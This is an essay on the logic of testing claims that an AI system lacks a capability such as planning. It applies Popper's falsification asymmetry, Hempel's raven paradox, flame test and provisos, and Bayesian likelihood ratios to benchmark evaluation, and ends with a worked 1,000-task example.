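# Testing claims that an AI system lacks a capability when the scope of the claim is unclear

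## What a claim that a system lacks a capability says

An absence claim is a claim that an AI system lacks some capability, such as planning or giving useful help to someone making a biological weapon. Researchers make such claims when they describe the limits of current methods, and developers make them when they decide whether a model is safe to release. The evidence is usually a set of tests that the system failed. How strongly those failures support the claim depends on its scope, which the people making it often leave unstated.

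"This model cannot plan" is a typical claim that a system lacks a capability. In AI research, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, such as loading packages onto trucks and driving them to the right cities. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues titled a 2022 workshop paper *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, referring to the text-generating systems behind chatbots. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) still cites that paper. *A complementary study on PlanGPT* (2026) examines one model to test the hypothesis that language models are not competent planners "as of now".

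Whether a system lacks a capability can depend on which tasks the speaker has in mind. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, note that a common test set for language models includes block-stacking puzzles with at most 5 blocks, which a good planner solves in 16 steps or fewer. Their own puzzles have up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps. A model could do well on the first set and still fail every puzzle in the second.

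The claim also leaves open what counts as success. Corrêa and his co-authors accept any plan that works and leave aside the harder problem of finding the shortest one, where conventional planning programs still have a decisive advantage. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) points out that a checker that looks only at the final state will also pass a run that reached the goal through an illegal move.

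A claim that a system "cannot" do a task may also leave unclear how often it fails. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them. The probability is practically zero on some tasks and high enough on others to call the model reliable. On the tasks in between, results vary a lot from one attempt to the next. "Cannot" might mean that the probability is practically zero, or only that the model is not reliable.

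Finally, the sentence doesn't specify prompts, tools or budget, which can matter a great deal. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested language models on the same planning tasks in two settings. When the model had to write out a whole plan at once, the best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When it had to act step by step through a set of tools, and any impossible action ended the attempt, no configuration got above 40%. The second setting is never harder in principle, because an agent with enough steps could read the task description, write the whole plan and then carry it out. The drop therefore comes from how the systems behave under those conditions, and "cannot plan" is closer to true in the second setting than in the first.

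*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as a behaviour with a score attached. A model has the capability if its average score, over specified ranges of questions and prompts, stays significantly above a threshold. Under this definition, a claim that uses different questions, prompts, scoring or threshold is about a different capability.

### The logical form

The scope of an absence claim is the set of tasks and conditions it is about. With the conditions held fixed, let D stand for the set of tasks. The claim then reads:

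*For every task x, if x is in D, the system fails x.*

Its denial is much more modest:

*There is some task in D that the system solves.*

"Fails" must be defined by what the speaker counts as success and how often the system must succeed, so one lucky success in a million random attempts need not count as solving the task.

The philosopher of science Karl Popper stressed the asymmetry between these two kinds of statement. A universal statement never follows from a list of single observations, but a single observation can contradict it. The reverse holds for statements that something exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper* gives the example that failing to see a unicorn in one place does not establish that there are none elsewhere. Likewise, a single success inside D is a counterexample that refutes an absence claim, but no number of failures proves the claim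 while D still contains tasks that nobody has tried.

Some claims cover so few cases that every one can be tested. Popper distinguished strictly universal statements, which apply to an unlimited number of cases, from statements about a finite list that someone could in principle go through. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, solved none of the 360 tasks that Corrêa and colleagues gave it. That result establishes that the model failed all of those tasks with that prompt and no tools. It doesn't establish that the model fails every planning task, or even every puzzle of the eight kinds in the test, because the researchers' recipe for generating tasks can produce any number of new ones.

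"Language models cannot plan" is broader still, because it generalizes across systems as well as tasks. GPT-3.5's score of zero was consistent with it. Corrêa and colleagues then found that GPT-5 solved 205 of the same tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, against 234 for the strongest conventional planner they ran. These results refute the general claim but do not affect the claim about GPT-3.5.

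GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the 360 tasks, which is enough to refute "it fails every task in D", though few people would describe a model with that record as able to plan. The claim that a model cannot plan *reliably* is about a rate, so a single success can't refute it and a single failure can't prove it. Either one requires a sample. Popper's asymmetry applies only to the strict "every task" version, and much of the disagreement over absence claims probably comes from people asserting the strict version and defending the looser one.

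Formal logic provides some rules for extending an absence claim. *A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) studies what groups of agents are unable to guarantee, whatever everyone outside the group does. If a group cannot secure a modest goal, it cannot secure a more demanding one that includes it. If a large group cannot secure a goal, no smaller group within it can. Neither rule holds in reverse. In the planning example, a system that cannot find any working plan cannot find the shortest one, but a system that fails to find the shortest may still find a working one. If tools count as members of the group, a model that fails with tools would also fail without them, but a model that fails without tools may succeed with them. Evaluators are tempted to infer failure with tools from failure without them, since testing without tools takes fewer resources.

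A single test result can fall into one of four places:

| | The system fails | The system succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Task inside D** | Fits the claim and may support it; does not prove it | Refutes the claim |
| **Task outside D** | Compatible with the claim; cannot refute it | Compatible with the claim; cannot refute it |

Only a success within D refutes the strict claim. Popper required a reproducible effect before rejecting a law, and an evaluator should likewise check that the success really occurred and that the system can repeat it. Once both are confirmed, no number of failures elsewhere in D can restore the strict claim.

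### When nobody knows whether the task is in scope

To use the table, an evaluator must know which row a task belongs in, but often knows only the result. The philosopher Carl Hempel analysed a negative test of this kind in 1945.

If the system failed a task, checking whether the task was in D may change how much support the claim has, but it cannot refute the claim. A failure inside D fits the claim, and a failure outside D is irrelevant to it. If the system solved the task, the same check can refute the claim, because a solved task inside D is a counterexample.

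Psychologists have found that people have surprising difficulty seeing this pattern. In the card-selection task, which Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, a person sees four cards showing D, K, 3 and 7 and knows that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The person must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a D always has a 3 on its reverse. Hardly anyone gives the right answer, which is D and 7, since only a D paired with something other than a 3 breaks the rule. In *Natural and contrived experience in a reasoning problem*, Wason and Shapiro (1971) found that 2 of 16 students solved the abstract version, compared with 10 of 16 when the rule was about journeys to Manchester by car.

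The test items for an absence claim can be represented as cards, with "in D" or "not in D" on one side and "failed" or "solved" on the other. Testing the claim requires turning over the cards that show "in D" (by running the test) and "solved" (by looking up the scope). Turning over "failed" corresponds to turning over the 3. The comparison is imperfect because the rule in the experiment covers only the four cards on the table, while an AI evaluation is nearly always a sample from a larger set. Wason and Shapiro suspected that some of their students also treated the cards as a sample and reasoned about what would make the rule more probable. That is a mistake in the puzzle but reasonable with test results, so a failed item of unknown scope may still give the claim some support, even though it can never refute it.

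In the planning study, it is unclear whether some of the solved tasks fall within the claim's scope. To test whether models could plan from formal structure alone, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name in their tasks with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 of the 360 tasks. But its written reasoning showed that it often recognised the underlying puzzle in four of the eight kinds of task, so memory of similar tasks may have helped it there. A strict critic could exclude all 97 successes in those four kinds, but would also need a reason to exclude every one of the 134 successes in the four kinds the model never recognised. Deciding whether the strict claim holds does not require examining the 129 failures.

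The critic can still avoid refutation by changing a definition after the result is in, which Popper admitted is always logically possible. With absence claims, the natural definition to change is the scope. For example, a critic might count a task as planning until a model solves it, then decide that it only ever needed pattern matching. Popper proposed a methodological rule forbidding such changes. In practice, this means writing down what belongs to D before running the test.

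### What it would take to have the capability

So far we have used "the system solves x" to mean that it has the capability, which is too crude. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin offer a more careful account, adapted from philosophical work on human abilities. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions (the prompt, the sampling method, the software around the model) under which, reliably across a range of test questions, the model's output succeeds whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task.

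The word "tried" is meant to exclude results that reflect something other than the capability being tested, and using it does not require assuming that the system has a mind. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will give the right answer, but nobody learns whether it can add. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural check. The output should change when something relevant to the task changes, such as 23 becoming 24, but not when an irrelevant detail changes, such as "+" becoming "plus". An evaluator discards the outputs that fail this check and looks at how reliably the rest succeed.

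In a test of a claim that a system lacks a capability, a refusal or an answer to a different question does not count as a failure, and a coincidental success does not count as a counterexample.

On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model is able to do something if it succeeds reliably under *some* set of conditions, so it is unable only if it falls short under *every* set. This makes inability harder to establish. In their protocol, the evaluator tries "several" sets of conditions and concludes that the model is unable if there is no set that works, but trying several sets cannot show that no set works. A negative verdict covers every set of conditions as well as a whole range of tasks, which is why evaluators of dangerous capabilities put so much effort into elicitation, the search for prompts, tools and further training that get a system's best performance. A claim that a system lacks a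 capability under stated conditions is narrower and easier to test.

Harding and Sharadin themselves raise a well-known objection to accounts of this type. If a developer trains a model so thoroughly against producing hate speech that no prompt makes it try, it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Yet it seems natural to say that the training removed the ability. Keith Lehrer described a human version in the 1960s, in which someone has such a phobia of red candies that he cannot even reach for one, though he would get it if he did. A possible repair is to require that the model have some practically available action that would lead to success, where availability is the probability that the model produces text amounting to that action. This probably works, but it makes ability a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how improbable an action must become before the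 ability is gone.

How much the objection matters depends on who is asking. Refusal training is far from perfect in practice, and a little further training undoes it. A developer about to publish a model's parameters should therefore care whether the model would succeed if it tried, since other people can make it try. A company that keeps the model behind its own filters has more reason to ask what the model can do with those filters in place, which Harding and Sharadin treat as a separate and narrower ability.

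### Two kinds of unknown membership

A failed test can leave open whether the task belongs to the claim's scope, D, and whether the system belongs to K, the class of systems that have the capability. To infer from a failure that the system lacks the capability, an evaluator needs a linking hypothesis, the assumption that any system in K would solve any task in D under the test conditions. Under this assumption, a failure on task x implies that the system is outside K or that x is outside D, but the failure alone does not establish which.

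In the benchmark that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues built, each of the 50 tasks has a formal model, hidden from the language models, that determines in advance whether a working plan exists. Ten of the tasks have no working plan. These ten fall outside the scope D of the claim "these systems cannot find working plans", because no planner could succeed on them. They are inside D for the claim "these systems cannot recognise when a goal is unreachable", and the systems gave the right verdict on them in under 10% of attempts. An evaluator without the formal models would have seen only that no plan worked on these ten tasks, and might well have counted them against the systems' ability to find plans.

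Even if a task is known to be in scope, it remains open whether the system belongs to K. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, since the cause may be an unstable output, ambiguous wording or a fault in the program that reads the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws a comparison with a child who fails a test about other people's mistaken beliefs because she misunderstood the wording of the question. Similarly, a language model may be unable to answer in the required format even though it assigns the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one. To determine whether the system belongs to K, the evaluator has to vary the prompts and conditions and watch how the system responds. To determine whether the task is in scope, the evaluator has to examine the task itself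 and find out whether it has a solution and is the kind of task the claim was about.

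## Hempel's flame test and the field of application of a hypothesis

All sodium salts burn yellow, so if a sample does not turn a flame yellow, a chemist can conclude that it contains no sodium salt without knowing in advance what the sample is. Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)*, used this test in an argument about which objects a general hypothesis concerns. Concluding that an AI system lacks a capability because it failed an evaluation is an inference of the same form.

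Hempel's larger aim was to define when evidence confirms a hypothesis, that is, supports it without necessarily proving it. He began with a criterion the French philosopher Jean Nicod stated in the 1920s, and his objections to it produced the raven paradox.

### The raven paradox

Nicod's criterion covers hypotheses of the form "All A are B". An A that is B confirms the hypothesis, and an A that is not B disconfirms it. Hempel added that anything that is not an A is irrelevant. For "all ravens are black", a black raven confirms the hypothesis, a white raven disconfirms it, and a white shoe is irrelevant.

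Nicod's criterion gives different results for the same hypothesis when it is worded differently. "All ravens are black" and "whatever is not black is not a raven" both exclude only ravens that are not black. Yet under the criterion, the black raven confirms only the first sentence and the white shoe only the second. The sentence "anything that is a raven and not black is both a raven and not a raven" also has this content, but no object could confirm it, because nothing can be both a raven and not a raven.

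Hempel therefore adopted the equivalence condition, which requires that whatever confirms one of two equivalent sentences also confirms the other. His main argument for it is that scientists deduce predictions from a hypothesis, and the deduction works equally well from any equivalent wording. Without the condition, the same prediction could be well supported under one wording of the hypothesis and unsupported under another. Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, derived the condition from a broader one, that evidence for a hypothesis is also evidence for everything that follows from it, which includes any equivalent hypothesis.

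The paradox needs only the equivalence condition and the least controversial part of Nicod's criterion, that an A that is B confirms "All A are B":

1. A white shoe is a non-black thing that is not a raven, so it confirms "whatever is not black is not a raven".
2. That sentence is equivalent to "all ravens are black".
3. So a white shoe confirms "all ravens are black".

Vranas (2003), in *Hempel's Raven Paradox*, tells a version in which a philosopher tries to convince his grandmother that every philosopher is brilliant. He picks a name at random from the telephone directory and finds that this person, Rex, is neither brilliant nor a philosopher. By the argument above, Rex is evidence for the claim, but the grandmother is unimpressed.

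Absence claims have the same problem. Let A be "task in D" and B be "task that the system fails". Then "the system fails every task in D" is equivalent to "every task that the system solves lies outside D". For example, if D is the set of planning tasks and crosswords are not in it, a chatbot that solves a crossword provides evidence that it cannot plan.

### Attaching a field of application

The obvious reaction is that shoes have nothing to do with a hypothesis about ravens. Hempel considered building this into the hypothesis. The scientist would state a "field of application" alongside "all ravens are black". Here the field would be the class of ravens, and only members of that class could confirm the hypothesis.

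Hempel rejected the proposal for two reasons. First, scientists don't state a field of application when they use general hypotheses, so anyone who adds one has to choose it more or less arbitrarily. The natural choice for "all P are Q" would be the class of all P's. But "all sodium salts burn yellow" is useful partly because chemists can apply it to a substance without knowing whether it contains sodium salts. If the flame stays colourless, they conclude that it contains none. If the field were the class of sodium salts, every substance correctly ruled out in this way would fall outside it.

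The second objection, a logical one, is that scientists reword hypotheses, combine them and draw consequences from them without keeping track of any fields. Suppose a chemist rewords the hypothesis as "whatever does not burn yellow is no sodium salt". Either its field has changed to things that don't burn yellow, or the chemist would have to explain why it has stayed the same. A theory of confirmation with fields would need rules for every such step, and scientists use no such rules.

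Hempel himself held that a hypothesis of the form "every P is a Q" applies to every object, because it rules out any object that is P but not Q. A shoe meets this condition as well as a black raven does. He accepted the paradoxical conclusion that a shoe confirms "every raven is black" and set out to explain why it seems wrong.

### Ice and the unknown substance

If someone held a piece of pure ice in a colourless flame, saw no yellow, and offered this as support for "all sodium salts burn yellow", it would seem absurd. But suppose a chemist holds an unknown substance in the flame, sees no yellow, and later finds by analysis that the substance contains no sodium salt. The hypothesis would lead us to expect this result, so the result seems to support it. Yet the ice and the unknown substance have the same relevant properties, since neither burned yellow and neither contains sodium salt.

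According to Hempel, the two experiments differ in what the experimenter knew beforehand. Ice was already known to contain no sodium salt, so burning it could not have refuted the hypothesis. If the flame stays colourless, the hypothesis implies only that the ice contains no sodium salt, which was already known. If the flame turns yellow, the hypothesis implies nothing further, because it allows other things to burn yellow too. With the unknown substance, the later analysis could have found sodium salt, which would have refuted the hypothesis. *Hempel and Confirmation Theory* (Sprenger, 2020) gives the example of a grey bird that resembles a raven. When a genetic analysis shows that the bird is a kind of crow, "all ravens are black" has survived a test that it might have failed.

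For an absence claim, the crossword corresponds to the ice. Everyone knew beforehand that it was not a planning task, so no result on it could count against "this model fails every planning task". A solved task that nobody has yet checked for membership in D, like the "solved" card in the card-selection puzzle, corresponds to the unknown substance.

Hempel's explanation has held up better than the formal theory he built around it. In that theory, roughly, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it logically implies that the hypothesis holds for the objects examined. As Sprenger reports, Branden Fitelson and James Hawthorne noticed that this theory cannot reproduce the verdict on the ice. "The ice did not burn yellow and contains no sodium salt" implies "if the ice is a sodium salt, it burns yellow", whatever the experimenter knew in advance. Fitelson concludes that Hempel's intuitions about the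 paradox were basically correct but that his theory should be abandoned. Hempel's explanation remains useful to an evaluator because it makes the order of discovery matter. A solved task that turns out to lie outside D supports the absence claim only if it could have turned out to lie inside.

### An undefined "if" is a different problem

An evaluator could conclude from this that they don't need to state the scope of a claim that an AI system lacks a capability. They might reason that if chemists never state a field of application, someone who says that language models cannot plan doesn't have to either.

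This confuses a hypothesis's field of application with its "if" part. A field of application is an extra label that limits which objects may confirm the hypothesis. The "if" part is the condition that gives the hypothesis definite content, such as being a sodium salt in "if something is a sodium salt, it burns yellow". Hempel objected to the label, but he never suggested that a hypothesis could do without a definite condition, and the flame test wouldn't work without one. Chemists know what a sodium salt is apart from how it burns, and they have other ways of detecting one. When they don't know whether a sample contains sodium salts, they lack a fact about the sample that further analysis can supply.

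Many absence claims leave their key terms undefined. Nobody can determine by analysis whether a task requires "real planning" if the speaker hasn't said what that is. The scope D is the "if" part of the claim, so leaving it undefined is like saying that all salts of a certain kind burn yellow without saying which kind. A colourless flame would then show only that the sample is not of that kind.

Other parts of Hempel's work also count against using him as an excuse here. His account of evidence assumes that, before a test, scientists have agreed on specific observation techniques that can settle whether an object has the properties in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel* describes his lifelong commitment to explication, which means replacing a vague term with a precise one that satisfies stated criteria.

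The evidence can't supply the missing definition afterwards either. Sprenger explains how the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with an invented colour word, "grue". An emerald is grue if people have observed it by a certain date and it is green, or if they first observe it after that date and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so by Hempel's formal criteria the same observations confirm "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which make incompatible predictions about emeralds first observed after that date. GPT-3.5's failures likewise fit both "it fails every planning task" and "it fails every planning task of these eight kinds but solves others", so anyone who cites those failures has to say which claim the failures are meant to support.

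### Later defences of Nicod and of restricted fields

Several philosophers have tried to defend the ordinary view that white shoes are irrelevant to whether all ravens are black. In *The Paradoxes of Confirmation*, von Wright (1965) revived the field of application under the name "range of relevance". He imagines an urn that contains balls and cubes, each black or white. Every ball drawn so far has been black, and the hypothesis is that all the balls in the urn are black. Drawing a white cube supports the hypothesis a little, because the draw could have produced a white ball. A white cube across the room is irrelevant. The range of relevance is therefore everything in the urn, including the cubes.

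On von Wright's account, "all ravens are black" is a different generalization depending on whether it is about ravens, birds, or all things. If the speaker doesn't name a range, the natural one is the class of ravens, and Nicod's criterion is correct within that range. An object outside the range is certain to conform, and von Wright proves that a confirmation that was certain in advance cannot make a generalization more probable. The equivalence condition holds as long as both wordings have the same range.

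This seems to me a matter of changing what counts as a complete hypothesis more than of refuting Hempel. 

Von Wright's range answers the charge of arbitrariness by making the speaker choose a range openly. It also handles the flame test, because the range can be the class of samples that a chemist might put in a flame, whether or not they contain sodium. An absence claim can work the same way. If the claim is about the planning tasks in a particular benchmark, and it takes some work to tell which items those are, then every item drawn from the benchmark is a test the claim could fail. But the range does not replace the "if" part of the hypothesis, because von Wright still needs to know which objects in the urn are balls.

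Goodman and Israel Scheffler held that evidence for a hypothesis should both fit it and count against a rival. A black raven fits "all ravens are black" and contradicts "no ravens are black", while a white shoe fits both. By this standard, a solved crossword is useless as evidence about planning because it fits both "the model fails every planning task" and "the model solves every planning task", whereas a failure inside D fits only the first.

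Rinard, in *A New Bayesian Solution to the Paradox of the Ravens*, comes closest to Nicod's original view. On this account, black ravens confirm the hypothesis that all ravens are black, and things that are not ravens are neutral whatever their colour, because "raven" is a more natural kind than "black". The solution covers any hypothesis "All F's are G" in which F is more natural than G. Block-stacking puzzles are plausibly a more natural class than "tasks that this model fails", so the account would probably cover the claim that the model fails all such puzzles. It is less clear that the account would cover a claim about a class that a critic has assembled from whatever the model happened to get wrong. In other probabilistic treatments, as Vranas describes, a white shoe also confirms the raven hypothesis, but only to a minute degree.

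### From a failed test to a missing capability

The flame test carries over most directly when the objects are systems instead of tasks. A system takes the place of the sample, having the capability takes the place of containing sodium salt, and passing the test takes the place of burning yellow:

1. Any system with the capability passes test T.
2. This system fails T.
3. So this system lacks the capability.

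The argument is valid and line 2 is usually easy to establish, so nearly all the doubt is about line 1, the linking hypothesis. Line 1 is clearly false if T consists of impossible tasks, such as the ten tasks in the benchmark by Miró López-Feliu and colleagues that have no working plan. Every system fails such a test, so line 1 would imply that nobody can plan.

We could protect line 1 by defining the capability as passing T, which makes the line true by definition. Hempel studied definitions of this kind for words such as "magnetic", which describe how a thing would react under suitable conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers defining "x is magnetic" as "if a small iron object is close to x, it moves towards x". If the "if" is read as in elementary logic, anything that never comes near iron counts as magnetic, including a brown cow. Similarly, if "the model can plan"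 means "if the model is given T, it passes", then any model that has never been given T counts as able to plan.

Hempel adopted a repair from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which defines "magnetic" only for things that undergo the test: if iron is nearby, x is magnetic if and only if the iron moves towards it. But magnets also produce a current when they move through a loop of wire. If both tests define the word, anything that undergoes both must pass both or fail both. That is a factual claim about the world, which a definition shouldn't be able to establish. For capabilities, the corresponding claim is often false. In the study by Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, systems did far better when they wrote out a whole plan than when they acted step by step. An evaluator can still define planning as passing one particular test, but then the conclusion in line 3 means only that the system failed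 that test.

### What a positive control can and cannot check

If the linking hypothesis is a factual claim, it needs evidence of its own. A chemist who doubts a colourless result can put a known sodium salt in the same flame as a positive control. If the flame turns yellow, the equipment can detect sodium. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the test or the hypothesis, and the earlier result is weak evidence that sodium is absent. In an AI evaluation, the positive control is a person or system known to have the capability and given the same test under the same conditions.

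The linking hypothesis says that any system with the capability passes T. If a control fails T, it is a counterexample to this hypothesis, provided that the evaluator was right about the control's capability. A pass is weaker evidence, because it shows that the test does not fail everyone but cannot prove that every capable system would pass. For example, a human expert may pass a test that a capable model fails because the model has to return its answer in an awkward format. A control is therefore more informative the more it resembles the system under test in the ways that might cause a false failure.

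Testing systems that are known to lack the capability does not check the linking hypothesis, just as putting ice in the flame does not check Hempel's hypothesis. If a program that answers 57 to every question fails a planning test, the linking hypothesis implies that it cannot plan, which was already known. If it passes, the linking hypothesis is still intact, but the evaluator learns that a system can pass without being able to plan. That is a reason to distrust successes on the test, but not failures.

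Another easy mistake is to use one failure twice, by inferring from a failed test that a model cannot plan and then listing the model among the incapable systems that the test correctly identified. The evaluator's only reason for calling the model incapable was the linking hypothesis. An evaluator who assumes that hypothesis will count every failing system as a correct identification, including any that can in fact plan.

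Hempel's paper describes two uses of the flame test. In the passage on fields of application, the chemist relies on the hypothesis to establish that the sample contains no sodium salt. In the passage on ice, a separate analysis has shown that the sample contains no sodium salt, so the colourless flame supports the hypothesis. Without that analysis, the chemist can use the test only in the first way.

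An evaluator therefore needs some evidence about the capability that doesn't come from T. In the planning benchmark, where T is the step-by-step test, the whole-plan results provide this evidence. They show that the linking hypothesis "any system that can find a working plan will pass the step-by-step test" is false.

### Provisos

More than forty years after the flame test, Hempel (1988), in *Provisoes*, raised a problem that affects every linking hypothesis. In his example, someone breaks a bar magnet in two and hangs the halves close together on long threads. The theory of magnetism predicts that they will swing into a straight line, but they won't if there is a strong magnetic field nearby, or a draught. The theory doesn't rule out these disturbances, so whoever makes the prediction has to assume they are absent, usually without saying so. Hempel calls such an assumption a proviso.

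The same applies to tests for a property. Iron filings that cling to a bar do not prove that it is a magnet, since the bar might be lead with glue on it. Hempel adds that even the reverse statement, the linking hypothesis that filings will cling if the bar is a magnet, is not strictly correct. Adding the proviso changes line 1 of the argument to "any system with the capability passes T, provided that nothing else affects the result in this run". A failure then shows only that the system lacks the capability *or* that something interfered.

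A prediction normally depends on many background assumptions, so a failed prediction does not show which of them is false (the Duhem–Quine thesis). Hempel went further, arguing that even a complete set of accepted theories would not logically imply the predicted observation, because no theory implies that the factors it covers are the only ones at work. An evaluator therefore cannot solve the problem by writing down more background theory.

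Weakening the linking hypothesis to a probabilistic one, such as "systems with the capability usually pass T", doesn't remove provisos either. We can't work out from the theory of magnetism how often draughts occur, and Hempel thought the same difficulty arises for statements that connect psychological states with behaviour. Claims about what a language model can do are probably in the same position, since we can't work out from an account of planning ability how often a software tool will crash halfway through a task.

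A proviso belongs to a particular application of a theory, not to the theory as a whole, so a positive control that passed last month does not show that nothing interfered today. A positive control can reveal only the kinds of interference that would affect it.

Hempel's example of justifiably blaming a failed prediction on interference is the discovery of Neptune. Newton's theory gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, so astronomers conjectured that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and they then found the planet. Someone who thinks a model failed a test because of a broken tool can do the same by naming the fault, fixing it and running the test again. Hempel warned that a theory defended by blaming some unspecified fault after every failure loses its power to predict anything. The claim that "the model could do it with better elicitation" has the same weakness if nobody specifies the elicitation.

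Scientists do sometimes succeed in keeping a hypothesis despite contrary results they can't explain. Robert Millikan measured the charges on tiny oil drops and concluded that all electric charge comes in multiples of one smallest amount. Felix Ehrenhaft ran similar experiments and found smaller charges. Millikan suggested that dust on the drops, evaporation or weakening batteries might be responsible, but Ehrenhaft worked hard to exclude such disturbances and still got deviant results. Nobody ever fully explained them. Hempel notes that Millikan had left some deviant measurements of his own unpublished, sometimes without even a guess at their cause. Physicists eventually sided with Millikan because others could not generally reproduce Ehrenhaft's results, and because Millikan's ideas also worked in quite different applications.

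## How much a failure counts when the task may lie outside the scope

A failed test can give an absence claim some support even when nobody knows whether the task was in scope. The likelihood ratio measures how much. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the result if a particular rival claim is true. Multiplying the earlier odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way.

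Philosophers worked out much of this while trying to solve the raven paradox. Hosiasson-Lindenbaum (1940), in *On confirmation*, appealed to the sizes of the classes involved. One of her examples was "every kitchen salt is soluble in water". Insoluble substances far outnumber salts, so finding that an insoluble substance is not a salt normally supports the sentence less than finding that a salt dissolves. She thought most general sentences were like this, because negative terms such as "not soluble" or "not black" usually cover more things than an ordinary noun does.

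Suppes (1966), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Paradoxes of Confirmation*, turned this into a rule. If two kinds of observation take about the same effort, we should make the one that is more likely to falsify the hypothesis. With his figures for "all ravens are black", one raven in 11 would not be black, but only about one non-black thing in ten million would be a raven, so we should look at ravens. For "all voters in this district are literate", we should look at illiterate adults instead of voters. Suppes assumes that 75% of adults there are literate voters, 5% are illiterate voters and 5% are illiterate non-voters, so one voter in 16 would be a counterexample, compared with one illiterate adult in two.

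The best way to test a claim that a model fails every task in some scope depends on how many tasks the model solves. If it solves very few, as when GPT-4.1 solved 20 of 360 planning tasks, the quickest test is to check whether those few are in scope. If it solves many tasks outside the scope, it is better to run tasks that are known to be inside it.

Karmon (2026) objects that class sizes explain only why a *single* white shoe counts for little. People see vastly more non-black things than ravens, and the small amounts of support add up. Suppose half of all ravens would be black if the hypothesis were false. On the usual assumptions, the non-black non-ravens that a person sees for every black raven together provide about 72% as much support as the raven. Benchmarks can also contain many tasks of doubtful relevance for each clearly relevant one, so an evaluator can't ignore the doubtful ones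 just because each counts for little.

### When a black crow counts against "all crows are black"

*The White Shoe Is a Red Herring* (Good, 1967) shows that an instance of a hypothesis can be evidence against it. Suppose we know that we live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 black crows, no other crows and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. We pick a bird at random and it is a black crow. This is about ten times as probable in the second world, so it is strong evidence against the hypothesis that all crows are black.

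Hempel (1967) replied that we should judge the evidence without background information, which Good's example includes. This reply may save the principle Hempel had in mind, but it doesn't help an evaluator, who always has some background information about where the test items came from.

Good also explained why the example seems so odd. We learn two things about the bird, and their weights, measured as logarithms of likelihood ratios, add up. Learning that the bird is a crow favours the second world by about 10 to 1, because that world has ten times as many crows. Learning that the crow is black favours the first world, but only by 1,001 to 1,000. Hosiasson-Lindenbaum had already pointed out that only the second step tests the hypothesis. "Every A is B" lets us predict that an object is B once we know that it is A, but not that it is A in the first place.

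How we chose the object therefore matters as much as its properties. Picking a known non-raven and then checking its colour is like holding Hempel's ice in the flame. Vranas reports that the philosopher Paul Horwich thought the standard probabilistic treatment could not distinguish such cases from a random draw. Vranas shows that it can, because the likelihood ratio is 1 when we draw the object from the non-ravens. Fitelson and Hawthorne point out in *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens* that probabilities can therefore express the distinction that Hempel's own theory could not.

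### A worked example with 1,000 tasks

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, of which 100 are in the scope of an absence claim. Of the 900 tasks outside the scope, the system solves 450. We want to compare two hypotheses:

- **H:** the system solves none of the 100 tasks in scope.
- **H′:** the system solves 10 of them.

H is the claim that the system lacks the capability. The table gives the likelihood ratio for several ways of choosing a task and several things an evaluator might learn about it.

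| Task chosen at random from | What the evaluator learns | Probability if H | Probability if H′ | Ratio (H to H′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scope | It fails | 1 | 0.900 | 1.11 |
| All 1,000 tasks | It fails | 0.550 | 0.540 | 1.019 |
| All 1,000 tasks | It fails and is in scope | 0.100 | 0.090 | 1.11 |
| All 1,000 tasks | It fails and is out of scope | 0.450 | 0.450 | 1 |
| All 1,000 tasks | It succeeds | 0.450 | 0.460 | 0.978 |
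| The failures only | It is in scope | 0.182 | 0.167 | 1.09 |
| The failures only | It is out of scope | 0.818 | 0.833 | 0.98 |

A failure on a task from the scope favours H by a factor of 1/0.9, or 1.11. If the evaluator doesn't know whether a task from the whole benchmark is in scope, a failure on it favours H by a factor of only 0.550/0.540, or 1.019. About six of these failures give as much evidence for H as one failure on a task from the scope.

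Looking up afterwards whether the task was in scope changes the ratio to 1.11 if it was and to 1 if it was not. The last two rows of the table follow from Good's rule for adding weights. The failure itself gives a ratio of 1.019. Finding that the failed task is in scope gives a further factor of 1.09, and the two multiply to 1.11. If the task is out of scope, the further factor is 0.98, which cancels the 1.019.

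An evaluator who picks only from the failures gets just the second factor, because the task was certain to be a failure. Finding that the task lies outside the scope then counts slightly against the absence claim. A larger share of the failures is in scope under H (100 of 550) than under H′ (90 of 540), so an out-of-scope failure is a little less expected under H. A critic who searches for an in-scope failure and publishes it provides no evidence for either hypothesis over the other, because such failures are plentiful under both.

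The figure of six failures to one overstates how much tests of unknown membership tell us, because it leaves out the successes. Suppose H is true and an evaluator picks a task at random 1,000 times, returning it to the pool each time. The average result is 550 failures and 450 successes. Each success favours H′ slightly, and together the successes almost cancel the failures. The whole run favours H by a factor of only 1.22, about as much as two failures on tasks known to be in scope.

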